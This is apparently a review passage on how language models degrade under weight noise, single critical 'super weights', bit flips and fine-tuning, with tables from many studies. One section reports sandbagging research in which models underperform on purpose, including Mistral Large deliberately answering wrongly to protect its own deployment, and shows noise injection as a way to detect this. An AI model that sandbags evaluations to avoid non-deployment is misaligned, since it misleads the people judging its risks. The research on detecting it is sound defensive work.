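Peng and colleagues tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained typical words of refusal. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a strength of 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights. The models kept refusing while their weights stayed close to the trained values. Outside that safe region, they stopped refusing almost at once but still wrote fluently. Without noise, all four complied with fewer than 3% of a larger set of 520 harmful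 requests, but the width of the safe region differed between them. Llama 3 stayed safest under noise, and Vicuna was the most fragile.

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement about other abilities to the scoring. They say Peng and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to correct answers, whereas Chen's group had the model write an answer and marked it right or wrong. When Chen's group scored Qwen2.5-7B by probability instead, the plateau disappeared and the curve became smooth. The two groups also scaled their noise differently, but this result shows that changing the scoring alone can remove the plateau.

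A simplified example shows why the effect is so strong when a model writes long answers. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, all of which must be right, and at each step the correct token leads its only rival by 3 units. Noise shifts each lead up or down at random, by an amount with standard deviation s:

- At s = 0.75, about 3 leads in 100,000 reverse, and 99.7% of solutions remain correct.
- At s = 1, one lead in 740 reverses, and 87% of solutions remain correct.
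- At s = 1.5, one lead in 44 reverses, and 10% of solutions remain correct.

The score is almost perfect at a noise level of 0.75 but has collapsed by the time the noise reaches 1.5. The average loss per token is already more than a quarter higher at 0.75. Both groups could therefore be describing the same damage, which raises the loss immediately but lowers right-or-wrong scores only when wrong answers begin to overtake correct ones.

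Chen and colleagues object that a basin is more than this kind of threshold. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, and repeated the request with nine noisy copies of the model. They always took the most probable token, so any change in wording had to come from the noise. All the copies refused, but in different words, so the noise evidently changed some tokens without changing the outcome. This supports the objection. But they tested only one prompt, and all the answers printed in the paper open with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The tokens that decided between refusing and complying had not changed, and a large lead in probability over the alternatives at those tokens would explain the result just as well.

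### How little a basin guarantees

A basin that withstands random noise might also protect a model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a new task. To study this, Chen and colleagues define a basin in terms of an average. If S(θ) is the model's score on a test, from 0 to 1, the model has a σ-basin when

S(θ) − average of S(θ + ε) ≤ τ

where ε is additive noise of strength σ and τ is the loss of score one is willing to accept. With τ = 0.02, for example, a model that scores 0.92 has a σ-basin if its noisy copies average at least 0.90.

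They then apply randomised smoothing, a method that other researchers developed to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Let p be the average score of the noisy copies, and suppose fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′. If the experimenter now adds the same kind of noise to the fine-tuned model, its average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖θ′ − θ‖ / σ)

The double bars denote the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The bound holds for any fine-tuning data and any direction of change. But it applies to the average of noisy copies, so the fine-tuned model without noise could score lower.

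Chen and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the bound falls to 0.5 when the length of the change reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the typical length of the noise is 0.003 times the square root of 7.6 billion, or about 260. The model withstands a random change of that length, but the guarantee ends at a length nearly 70,000 times shorter.

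The gap is so large because the noise spreads over 7.6 billion directions and moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one of them. A model's ability to withstand this noise is weak evidence about what happens when its weights move further along a single chosen direction.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further than 0.004, the distance at which the bound reaches 0.5. Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of training moved Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary instruction training on the Alpaca dataset moved it by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training on harmful requests moved it by only 0.071, but that is still 18 times 0.004, and the guaranteed score at that distance is practically zero. To guarantee a score of 0.5 at a distance of 3.14, the model would have to keep a score of 0.9 under noise with a σ of about 2.5, but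 its programming score was already zero at a σ of 0.006.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. They give the region's radius as 0.01, but at that distance their formula guarantees a score of only 2%. They argue that most fine-tuning is still safe because it moves the weights no farther than the length of the noise, which they put at 251. But distance is a poor guide to harm, since in their own experiments safety collapsed quickly when the weights moved in the direction of training on harmful requests, while the other abilities remained intact.

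### Longer pre-training

Chen and colleagues report that the basin gradually widens during pre-training, and suggest that training beyond the point where the loss stops improving much could make a model sturdier. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the reverse. In their experiments, the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. The two studies used different models and tested them in different ways:

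| | Chen and colleagues | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 type, 127 million parameters | Mainly 30 million parameters, also 15 and 90 million |
| Training text | About 20 billion tokens | 4 to 128 billion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | Up to about 160 | About 130 to 4,300 in the 30-million model |
| What they compared | Successive stages of training | Separate training runs of different lengths |
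| Measure | Width of the basin in plotted curves | Rise in perplexity at a fixed noise strength |
| Noise | Same σ for every weight | Scaled to the spread of the weights before training |

Chen and colleagues describe their run as using eight times the usual number of training tokens, so the figures given here for that run assume the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Measuring damage by perplexity rather than loss can't explain the result. Perplexity falls as a model trains, so a given rise in loss produces a smaller rise in perplexity. Springer and colleagues found that the rise in perplexity grew, so the rise in loss must have grown even more. Neither group increases the noise as the weights grow during training. Larger weights should make fixed noise less harmful, which would hide an increase in sensitivity rather than create one.

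The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues stopped at around 160 tokens per parameter, near the point where Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models began. A basin could widen early in training and narrow later. The learning rate may also matter. Springer and colleagues compared only models that had finished training, with the learning rate lowered to zero, whereas a model midway through a run is usually still taking large steps. Nobody seems to have tested one model across both ranges of training with the same noise and the same measure, so the conflict is unresolved.

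Longer training makes the model more sensitive to noise, but the undamaged model also keeps improving. Springer and colleagues found that the noisy model's perplexity first fell with longer training, then rose once the growing damage outweighed the improvement. The turning point came earlier with stronger noise.

Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern in a larger model. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, did worse after instruction training if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions. A 7-billion-parameter version showed no such harm at 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 430, which fits the idea that the harm appears only when a model trains on a very large number of tokens for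 its size.

The training algorithm also makes a difference. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such algorithms, AdamW and the newer Muon, on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon reached a lower pre-training loss with every amount of data. The Muon models also forgot less during fine-tuning when pre-trained on little data, but with enough data the AdamW models forgot less. For one mathematics dataset, this reversal occurred at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at only 10 in the largest.

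They attribute the change to a ratio: the correct token's logit minus the average wrong logit, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. If the difference is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 5. When noise disturbs the logits, a higher ratio means that more wrong tokens stay below the correct one. Muon models had the higher ratio with little data and AdamW models had it with a lot, so a low loss alone does not make a model robust to this noise.

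### Training a model to withstand noise

Noise can also be part of training. Chen and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 of the same size by adding fresh noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights at each step, calculating how to reduce the loss of the noisy model, and applying that update to the clean weights. Training therefore favours weights whose whole neighbourhood works well. They called the method GO and compared it with ordinary training:

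| Loss on general text | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| σ = 0.01 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| σ = 0.02 | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| σ = 0.035 | 7.41 | 3.52 |

The method raised clean loss by 0.06 and made the model far more robust. It also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning. After a longer run of 300,000 steps, clean loss was 2.94 with ordinary training and 2.97 with noise. Instruction training on Alpaca then raised these losses to 3.49 and 3.37.

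In experiments by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning the ordinary model on mathematical text raised its loss on general text to 7.64, slightly higher than the strongest random noise did, although by the units in their table fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far. They also claim that ordinary fine-tuning can do no more harm than random noise, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their results contradict this claim if one compares changes that move the weights the same distance.

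Robustness to noise also doesn't always predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. One comparison model, trained with strong random noise on its activations, had a loss of only 3.72 under the strongest weight noise. But fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its loss to 9.79 at the furthest distance tested, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model, which was much less robust to noise. GO did well on both measures, but its robustness to noise may not be the only reason it resisted forgetting.

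Other evidence suggests that the benefits of training with noise depend on its purpose. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) reports that adding noise to the weights during training had no clear benefit over standard training, but those experiments measured performance without noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studied robustness to noise, comparing random noise with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network against an approximation of the most harmful small change to its weights. The sharpness-aware method did better when the noise was weak but did poorly when it was strong. The GPT-2 results follow the same pattern. At σ = 0.01, a sharpness-aware model had a loss of 3.12, compared with 3.13 for GO, but at σ = 0.035 its loss was 5.01, compared with 3.52.

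### Diffusion and autoregressive models

The models discussed so far in this section are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right and never go back. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested which type tolerates multiplicative noise better. They were interested in analog chips, which save energy by calculating inside the memory but store each weight with some error. They kept one set of errors fixed for a whole test, as a real chip would, and added no noise to the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into scores.

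In simulations on eight benchmarks, two autoregressive models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better without noise than two diffusion models of similar size. At σ = 0.1, the autoregressive models no longer led. At σ = 0.3, the diffusion models were ahead on every test, by 20 to 45 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues also ran the largest matrix multiplications on a cluster of 16 real chips, with an effective σ of 0.15. On mathematical word problems, the autoregressive Llama-3-8B's score fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while the diffusion model LLaDA-8B's fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. They estimate that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise as autoregressive models of the same size.

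Comparing two finished models leaves many differences uncontrolled. Llama had trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as LLaDA, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that LLaDA's robustness doesn't come from more training. But if Springer and colleagues are right, the longer training could be what made Llama fragile. To control for such differences, Feng and colleagues also trained small pairs of models with matched sizes and training settings. On the chips, noise raised the autoregressive model's loss by 1.14% at 45 million parameters and 0.75% at 125 million, compared with 0.84% and 0.19% for the diffusion model.

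The advantage might come from errors averaging out over the rounds. Feng and colleagues tested this by drawing new noise for every round, which should help if averaging matters, but found no consistent improvement. They favor the explanation that a diffusion model can leave a doubtful token until it has more context, whereas an autoregressive model has to choose immediately and build on any mistake. When they forced the 45-million-parameter diffusion model to settle a token in the first round, 83.5% of its later output differed from what it should have been. Waiting eight rounds reduced this to 26.5%.

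More rounds also helped LLaDA. With the noise added, it lost 40% of its score on the word problems when it used 64 rounds but only 4% when it used 512, although each answer then took almost eight times as long.

Delayed choice is a convincing explanation for written answers, but it can't explain why loss rose less for the diffusion models in the matched pairs. Researchers normally calculate loss by giving the model the correct surrounding text, so an early mistake can't spread. The difference must have another cause, perhaps the diffusion models' training task, which teaches them to predict words from incomplete text.

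### When noise raises the score

Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it can make a model perform better if the model is underperforming on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it matters because companies and governments use test scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that sandbagging takes extra processing on top of the ability itself, so weak noise might disrupt that processing before it destroys the ability.

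They made open models underperform in three ways. First, they instructed a model to answer incorrectly. Second, they used "password-locked" models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Third, they told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best, but also had it read a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well in mathematics.

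For each test, Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the series with five different draws of noise. They then divided the best score from any noisy copy by the original model's score. A ratio of 1.5 means the best noisy copy scored 50% higher than the original.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when trying normally | Ratio when underperforming |
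|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematical word problems | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, mathematical word problems | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, mathematical word problems | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

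The ratio was significantly higher for the underperforming model in all 17 combinations of model and test that used instructions. Each ratio uses the best of about 500 scores, and a few of those will beat the original by luck, so the normal models' ratios slightly above 1 don't show that noise improved them. As expected, the normal models' scores declined as σ increased.

Some of the gains may also be weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than they seem. On a four-option test, a model that can identify the correct answers and avoids them can score well below the 25% expected from guessing. If noise merely made such a model guess, its score might rise from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 2.5, without the model recovering any knowledge. The math problems are better evidence because guessing almost never produces the right number.

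Mistral Large is the most realistic case, since nobody told it to fail. It solved about 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two of its noisy copies solved all 30. The original model's written reasoning mentioned giving wrong answers to protect its deployment, but the reasoning of those two copies didn't mention the note. The size of the recovery is uncertain because there were only 30 problems and the best copies were chosen on those same problems.

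Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect underperforming models from the ratio alone. It was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training data. They caution that only one of their cases involved a model that underperformed without explicit instructions or special training to do so, and that noise may destroy harder skills, such as software engineering, before it disrupts the underperformance. Later independent tests of the method have had mixed results.

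## When a very small change destroys the model

Changing one critical weight, or even one bit, can leave a language model unable to write a sentence, even though slight random noise in every weight can leave the same kind of model's scores unchanged. Random noise rarely reveals this fragility because it barely changes any single weight.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero and left the other billions unchanged. The model then produced gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, including some larger than the one they had zeroed.

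| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| One super weight removed | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| One super weight removed, its main effect restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The paper calls such a weight a super weight and describes the damaged model as guessing. Guessing would average about 29% on these tests, and the damaged model scored higher, so it may have kept a little ability. On the one test with no answer options, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

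The super weight is in an early feed-forward block. The block first expands the vector it receives, then uses a "down-projection" matrix to shrink the result back to the width of the residual stream. In this matrix, the super weight multiplies an input that is already large, so the product is far larger than the other terms in the same sum. If the input is 1,000 and the weight is 0.8, for example, the product is 800, while the other terms might add up to about 1. The block adds the total to one coordinate of the residual stream, creating a "massive activation". Other researchers had already found massive activations but had not explained where they came from.

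Later layers add their outputs to the stream, so the massive activation stays in the same coordinate through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrank this activation by 75%. The intact model continued "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold, so the super weight helps keep very common tokens from displacing meaningful ones.

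Yu and colleagues also restored the massive activation while leaving the super weight at zero. They report recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy, but this figure is probably too high. On two of the seven tests, the published scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery was about 31%. The super weight must therefore also act in some other way.

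Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed published super weights in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
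| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on the science test even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The test measures only which of four given answers the model assigns the highest probability, and a model that can no longer write can still rank four answers fairly well. An experimenter who used only this test would have seen moderate damage.

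In five other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. Their evidence supports the claim that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical. They conclude more broadly that the collapse doesn't apply to all language models, but Yu and colleagues had not chosen their super weights by size, so the five models may have super weights that this test missed. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed.

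The critical positions do not depend much on the text. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time. They also found that a model can break without losing any weights. Training only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in down-projection matrices instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

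With more training, the rest of the network can learn to do without a super weight, as it can with many pruned heads. In *Superweight surgery*, an informal experiment on OLMo-1B, a small trained patch learned a new solution spread over many weights instead of rebuilding what the deleted weight had done.

### Harmful directions that random noise misses

Deleting a super weight moves the model a very short distance in weight space. The largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83, so zeroing two weights moves the model a distance of at most 1.2. Adding noise with a σ of 0.001 to all 1.28 billion weights moves it about 36, or 30 times as far, but changes each super weight by only about 0.001.

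A harmful change can also involve every weight at once. Chen and colleagues, who found basins under random noise, also searched the same models for the most harmful change of the same length. Along that direction, scores for knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety had already collapsed to their worst at the smallest step they plotted, so the experiment doesn't show how much shorter a harmful step could be.

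Random sampling almost never finds such a direction because a model has so many weights. In a model with d weights, a random step of length r typically moves the model only r/√d along a harmful direction v. With 7.6 billion weights, √d is about 87,000. The probability that a random step has even a thousandth of its length along v is less than 1 in 10^1,600, because that component would have to be 87 times its typical size.

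A model may have many harmful directions, but their number does little to help random sampling find them. With a million such directions, all at right angles to one another, the part of a random step that lies along them combined would still be only about 1% of the step's length.

The curvature formula for random noise shows how large the difference in damage can be. For small changes, noise raises the loss by ½σ²Tr(H) on average, and has a typical length of σ√d. A step of that length along a single direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½σ²dλ. Dividing the second by the first gives

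harm along one direction / average harm from noise = λ / (Tr(H)/d)

The denominator on the right is the average curvature over all directions. Suppose a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 10 in one direction and zero in every other. Adding noise with a σ of 0.001 to each weight raises the loss by 0.000005 on average. A step of the same length in the curved direction raises it by 5, a million times as much. Real models are less extreme, and the formula fails for large changes.

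Testing more random directions doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues are 99% confident that more than 90% of directions are harmless to safety in Qwen2.5-7B, but reaching that confidence takes only 44 harmless draws in a row. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one direction in a million is harmful would take about 4.6 million harmless draws, and a harmful direction could still exist.

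### Why a flipped bit is unlike noise

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and radiation, ageing parts or a low supply voltage can flip one of them from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers simulate such faults in software to learn which ones matter. The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format, float16, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent that sets the scale, and ten for a fraction that gives the digits. A weight of 0.2 changes as follows:

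| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.2001 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.137 |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 13,100 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies this weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The other 15 possible flips change it by 0.6 at most. The average change over all 16 flips is about 819, which isn't close to the change from any single flip.

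Gaussian noise doesn't produce errors like this. With a σ of 0.003, moving a weight from 0.2 to 13,100 would take a draw more than four million standard deviations from the mean. A model's tolerance of Gaussian noise is therefore a poor predictor of its tolerance of bit flips, even when most flips change weights less than the noise does.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared bit positions by flipping one bit at a time in the activations of three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-mini normally answers 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flipping the highest exponent bit reduced this to 62.8%, while flipping a bit in any other position left it above 80%.

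In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into individual graphics processor instructions. In the 32-bit numbers they used, flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a value by 2¹²⁸. In one run, a flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread until the output was wrong. Flipping this bit changed the output without any warning in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Flips in low-order bits still crashed the program in roughly 10 to 20% of runs, because many instructions calculate memory addresses rather than the model's numbers.

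Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in whole-number formats, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32, so a flip can do equally extreme damage. But it has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit.

### Rare collapses in a small model

A single flipped bit can ruin a model even when its weights are stored in a whole-number format, which has no exponent. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small open model, as whole numbers from −128 to 127, each multiplied by a scale factor. They then flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial for a model of this size.

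They ran 500 trials. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most, but it rose above 100 in 26 (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. They examined some of the collapsed models and found individual flips that could cause a collapse alone. If each collapse came from a single flip, only about one flip in four million would be that harmful.

The harmful flips they traced all affected weights that multiply the same input. This input reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A weight's error is multiplied by its input, so an error of 0.5 changes the layer's output by 3 when the input is 6, but by only 0.1 when the input is 0.2. The super weight in Llama-7B also multiplies an unusually large input, which helps explain why a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance.

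Liu and Chen tested this explanation by rewriting the models to spread the influence of the large inputs over many coordinates, without changing the layers' calculations apart from rounding. An input of 6 spread evenly over 768 coordinates leaves about 0.2 in each, no more than the neighbouring coordinates normally have. They then saw no collapses in experiments of 1,000 random trials. This supports the explanation, although a failure rate of up to about 0.3% could also produce no collapses in 1,000 trials.

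Deliberately chosen bit flips are far more dangerous than random ones. Liu and Chen cite another study in which three such flips ruined an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, a model more than 60 times the size of OPT-125M.

### Where and when faults matter

Huang and colleagues tested three models on 13 tasks, with one flip per run at a random place in the model. Averaged over the models, no task lost more than about five percentage points, but some parts of the models were much more sensitive than others. The down-projection was the most sensitive part of the last layer. Flips there reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8% in Phi, from 82.1% to 72.1% in DeepSeek and from 85.0% to 74.6% in Gemma. Huang and colleagues suggest that an error becomes more concentrated when the matrix shrinks a wide vector to a narrower one.

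In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, based on experiments with OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They found that the most sensitive matrices were the down-projection and the attention output matrix, which write their results to the residual stream just before a normalisation step. That step can let one large error damage all the other numbers in a vector. Suppose 99 of the 100 numbers have a size of 1 and an error turns the last into 1,000. The normalisation divides the whole vector by about 100, so the 99 correct numbers shrink to about 0.01. This explanation covers both matrices, even though the attention output matrix usually doesn't shrink its input.

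The size of the individual errors mattered as well as their total. Xie and colleagues kept the total error constant but divided it into anything from a few large errors to many small ones. The sensitive matrices tolerated many small errors, which is closer to what weight noise produces, but a few large ones ruined the result. The other matrices tolerated both extremes and did worst with a moderate number of medium-sized errors.

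Chai and colleagues found that the most vulnerable part was the final matrix, which produces the token scores. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the faults that changed this matrix's output also changed the model's answer. For the normalisation steps, the figure was generally below 2%. Xie and colleagues studied errors that enter a normalisation step rather than faults that occur within it, so the two findings don't conflict.

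The studies disagree about which layers are weakest. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable unless the error was in the last three or four layers, where it fell slightly. They suggest that later layers normally correct an error if enough of them remain. Xie and colleagues found the early layers more vulnerable. The number of errors may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues injected a single flip, which later layers might correct, whereas Xie and colleagues injected errors throughout a layer at a given rate, and that many errors in an early layer could spoil the input to every layer after it. Chai and colleagues found that the pattern varied between models. The first layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 stood out, with an error rate close to 0.3.

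The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A model first reads the whole prompt and stores keys and values for its tokens, then writes the answer one token at a time. Xie and colleagues found that errors during reading did more harm than errors during writing, because every later token uses the stored values. In Huang and colleagues' programming tasks, a flipped weight bit reduced average accuracy on one test from 42.4% to 38.2% if it occurred during reading, to 37.4% at the first token of the answer, and to only 41.9% at a random later token. Later faults had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, but only because the first token already contains the answer.

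Even among later tokens, a few can be critical. Huang and colleagues took one math problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the solution. Accuracy stayed near 100% for most of these tokens but fell by up to 10% for two of them.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, or "experts", are similarly tolerant of some faults and fragile to others. Flipping weight bits while the model read the prompt lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi on science questions by 0.7 percentage points. This was half the drop in the ordinary version, because many flips landed in experts that were not in use. But a fault in the router, which chooses the experts, could be severe even though the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also reports that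 a very small number of experts are pivotal in open models of this type.

### What an average leaves out

Average performance can decline smoothly with damage even when no single model degrades gradually, because added faults can make more runs fail while the rest lose nothing. Chai and colleagues injected one to eight faults per run and counted how often the program crashed or its output changed. The rate rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight faults would cause failures in 85.9% of runs, almost exactly the measured rate. Extra faults therefore seem to act mainly as extra chances to hit something critical.

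The mean perplexity can also be unlike that of any run. Suppose that, out of 500 damaged copies of a model, 474 have a perplexity of 30, 25 have 150 and one has 6,442. The mean is 49, which suggests moderate damage, but no copy has a perplexity near 49. The median is 30, and it would be the same if the other 26 copies had not failed.

A small number of draws may miss the failures. At the 5.2% rate that Liu and Chen measured, an experimenter who tries five random draws has a 77% chance of seeing no collapse. It takes 57 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A damage curve should therefore come with the mean, the number of draws, the worst result, and the share of runs that cross a stated threshold for failure. Those figures describe only the kind of damage the experimenter sampled. Random draws of Gaussian noise, however many, would be very unlikely to reveal a super weight.

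## Which abilities are lost first

Damage seldom lowers all of a model's scores equally. When Chen and colleagues added noise to Llama and Qwen models, programming scores began to fall at lower noise levels than general knowledge scores. This difference could mean that the two abilities depend on different parts of the model, or only that one test is easier to fail. Neuropsychologists, who study patients with brain damage to learn how the healthy mind works, have argued about this problem for decades, and researchers who damage language models have borrowed their terms.

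### Single and double dissociation

Suppose researchers switch off one set of heads, A, and test the model on grammar and arithmetic. They then restore A, switch off an equally large set, B, and repeat the tests. The scores here are invented:

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| A switched off | 88% | 50% |
| B switched off | 52% | 87% |

Damaging A alone impairs arithmetic and spares grammar, a pattern called a single dissociation. This isn't enough to show that arithmetic depends on A and grammar doesn't, because both tasks might draw on one common pool of capacity. If grammar needs 40% of the pool and arithmetic needs 80%, any damage that destroys 30% of it would ruin arithmetic and spare grammar, wherever in the model the damage occurred. Equal scores in the intact model don't rule this out, because the correct answers in grammar may have a wide lead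 over the wrong ones, while those in arithmetic have a narrow lead that disappears under slight damage.

With the result for B, the table shows a double dissociation, which a common pool can't explain. To impair grammar, B would have to leave less than 40% of the pool, and arithmetic would then fail as well. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe double dissociation as neuroscience's gold standard for showing that a system has separate parts. They measure its strength with an index:

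index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two side effects

In the table, the intended losses are 40 points for arithmetic and 38 for grammar, and the side effects are 2 and 3 points. The index is therefore 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35. It would approach 1 for a perfect double dissociation, and negative values count as 0.

### Stored facts and information in the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of which abilities large language models lose first as their size is reduced. It compared full-size models with copies that had individual weights deleted and with smaller models trained from scratch. Cutting the size by more than 30% clearly harmed recall of facts from the training data. Yet models 60 to 70% smaller could still do most of what the full-size models did with information in the prompt, such as finding an answer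 in a long passage or working out a rule from a few examples.

This is a single dissociation. We might expect it because a model has to store every fact somewhere in its weights, but it can use one mechanism to copy from any prompt. The order may also depend on which parts the experimenter removes. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens, so pruning them should especially harm tasks that rely on the prompt. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's experiments, GPT-2 could no longer choose between Mary and John after losing 30% of its heads, although both names were in the prompt.

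Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for separate heads for the two abilities. They divided 570 questions into 3,402 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt or another source) and recall (using stored knowledge). They trained a classifier to identify the function from the heads' outputs, and selected the heads that contributed most to its decisions. Then they shrank those heads' outputs to about a thousandth of their normal size. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

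The scores are the percentage of answers that stayed close to what the intact model had written:

| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen shows a double dissociation, since suppressing each set of heads mainly disrupted that set's own function, compared with suppressing random heads. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did. This may be because the prompt for each step included the earlier steps and their answers, so even a question about stored knowledge required some reading of the prompt. The sets in Llama also varied in size, from 59 heads for calculation to 139 for inference, and suppressing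 a larger set would do more damage whatever its heads normally did.

### Word-for-word memory

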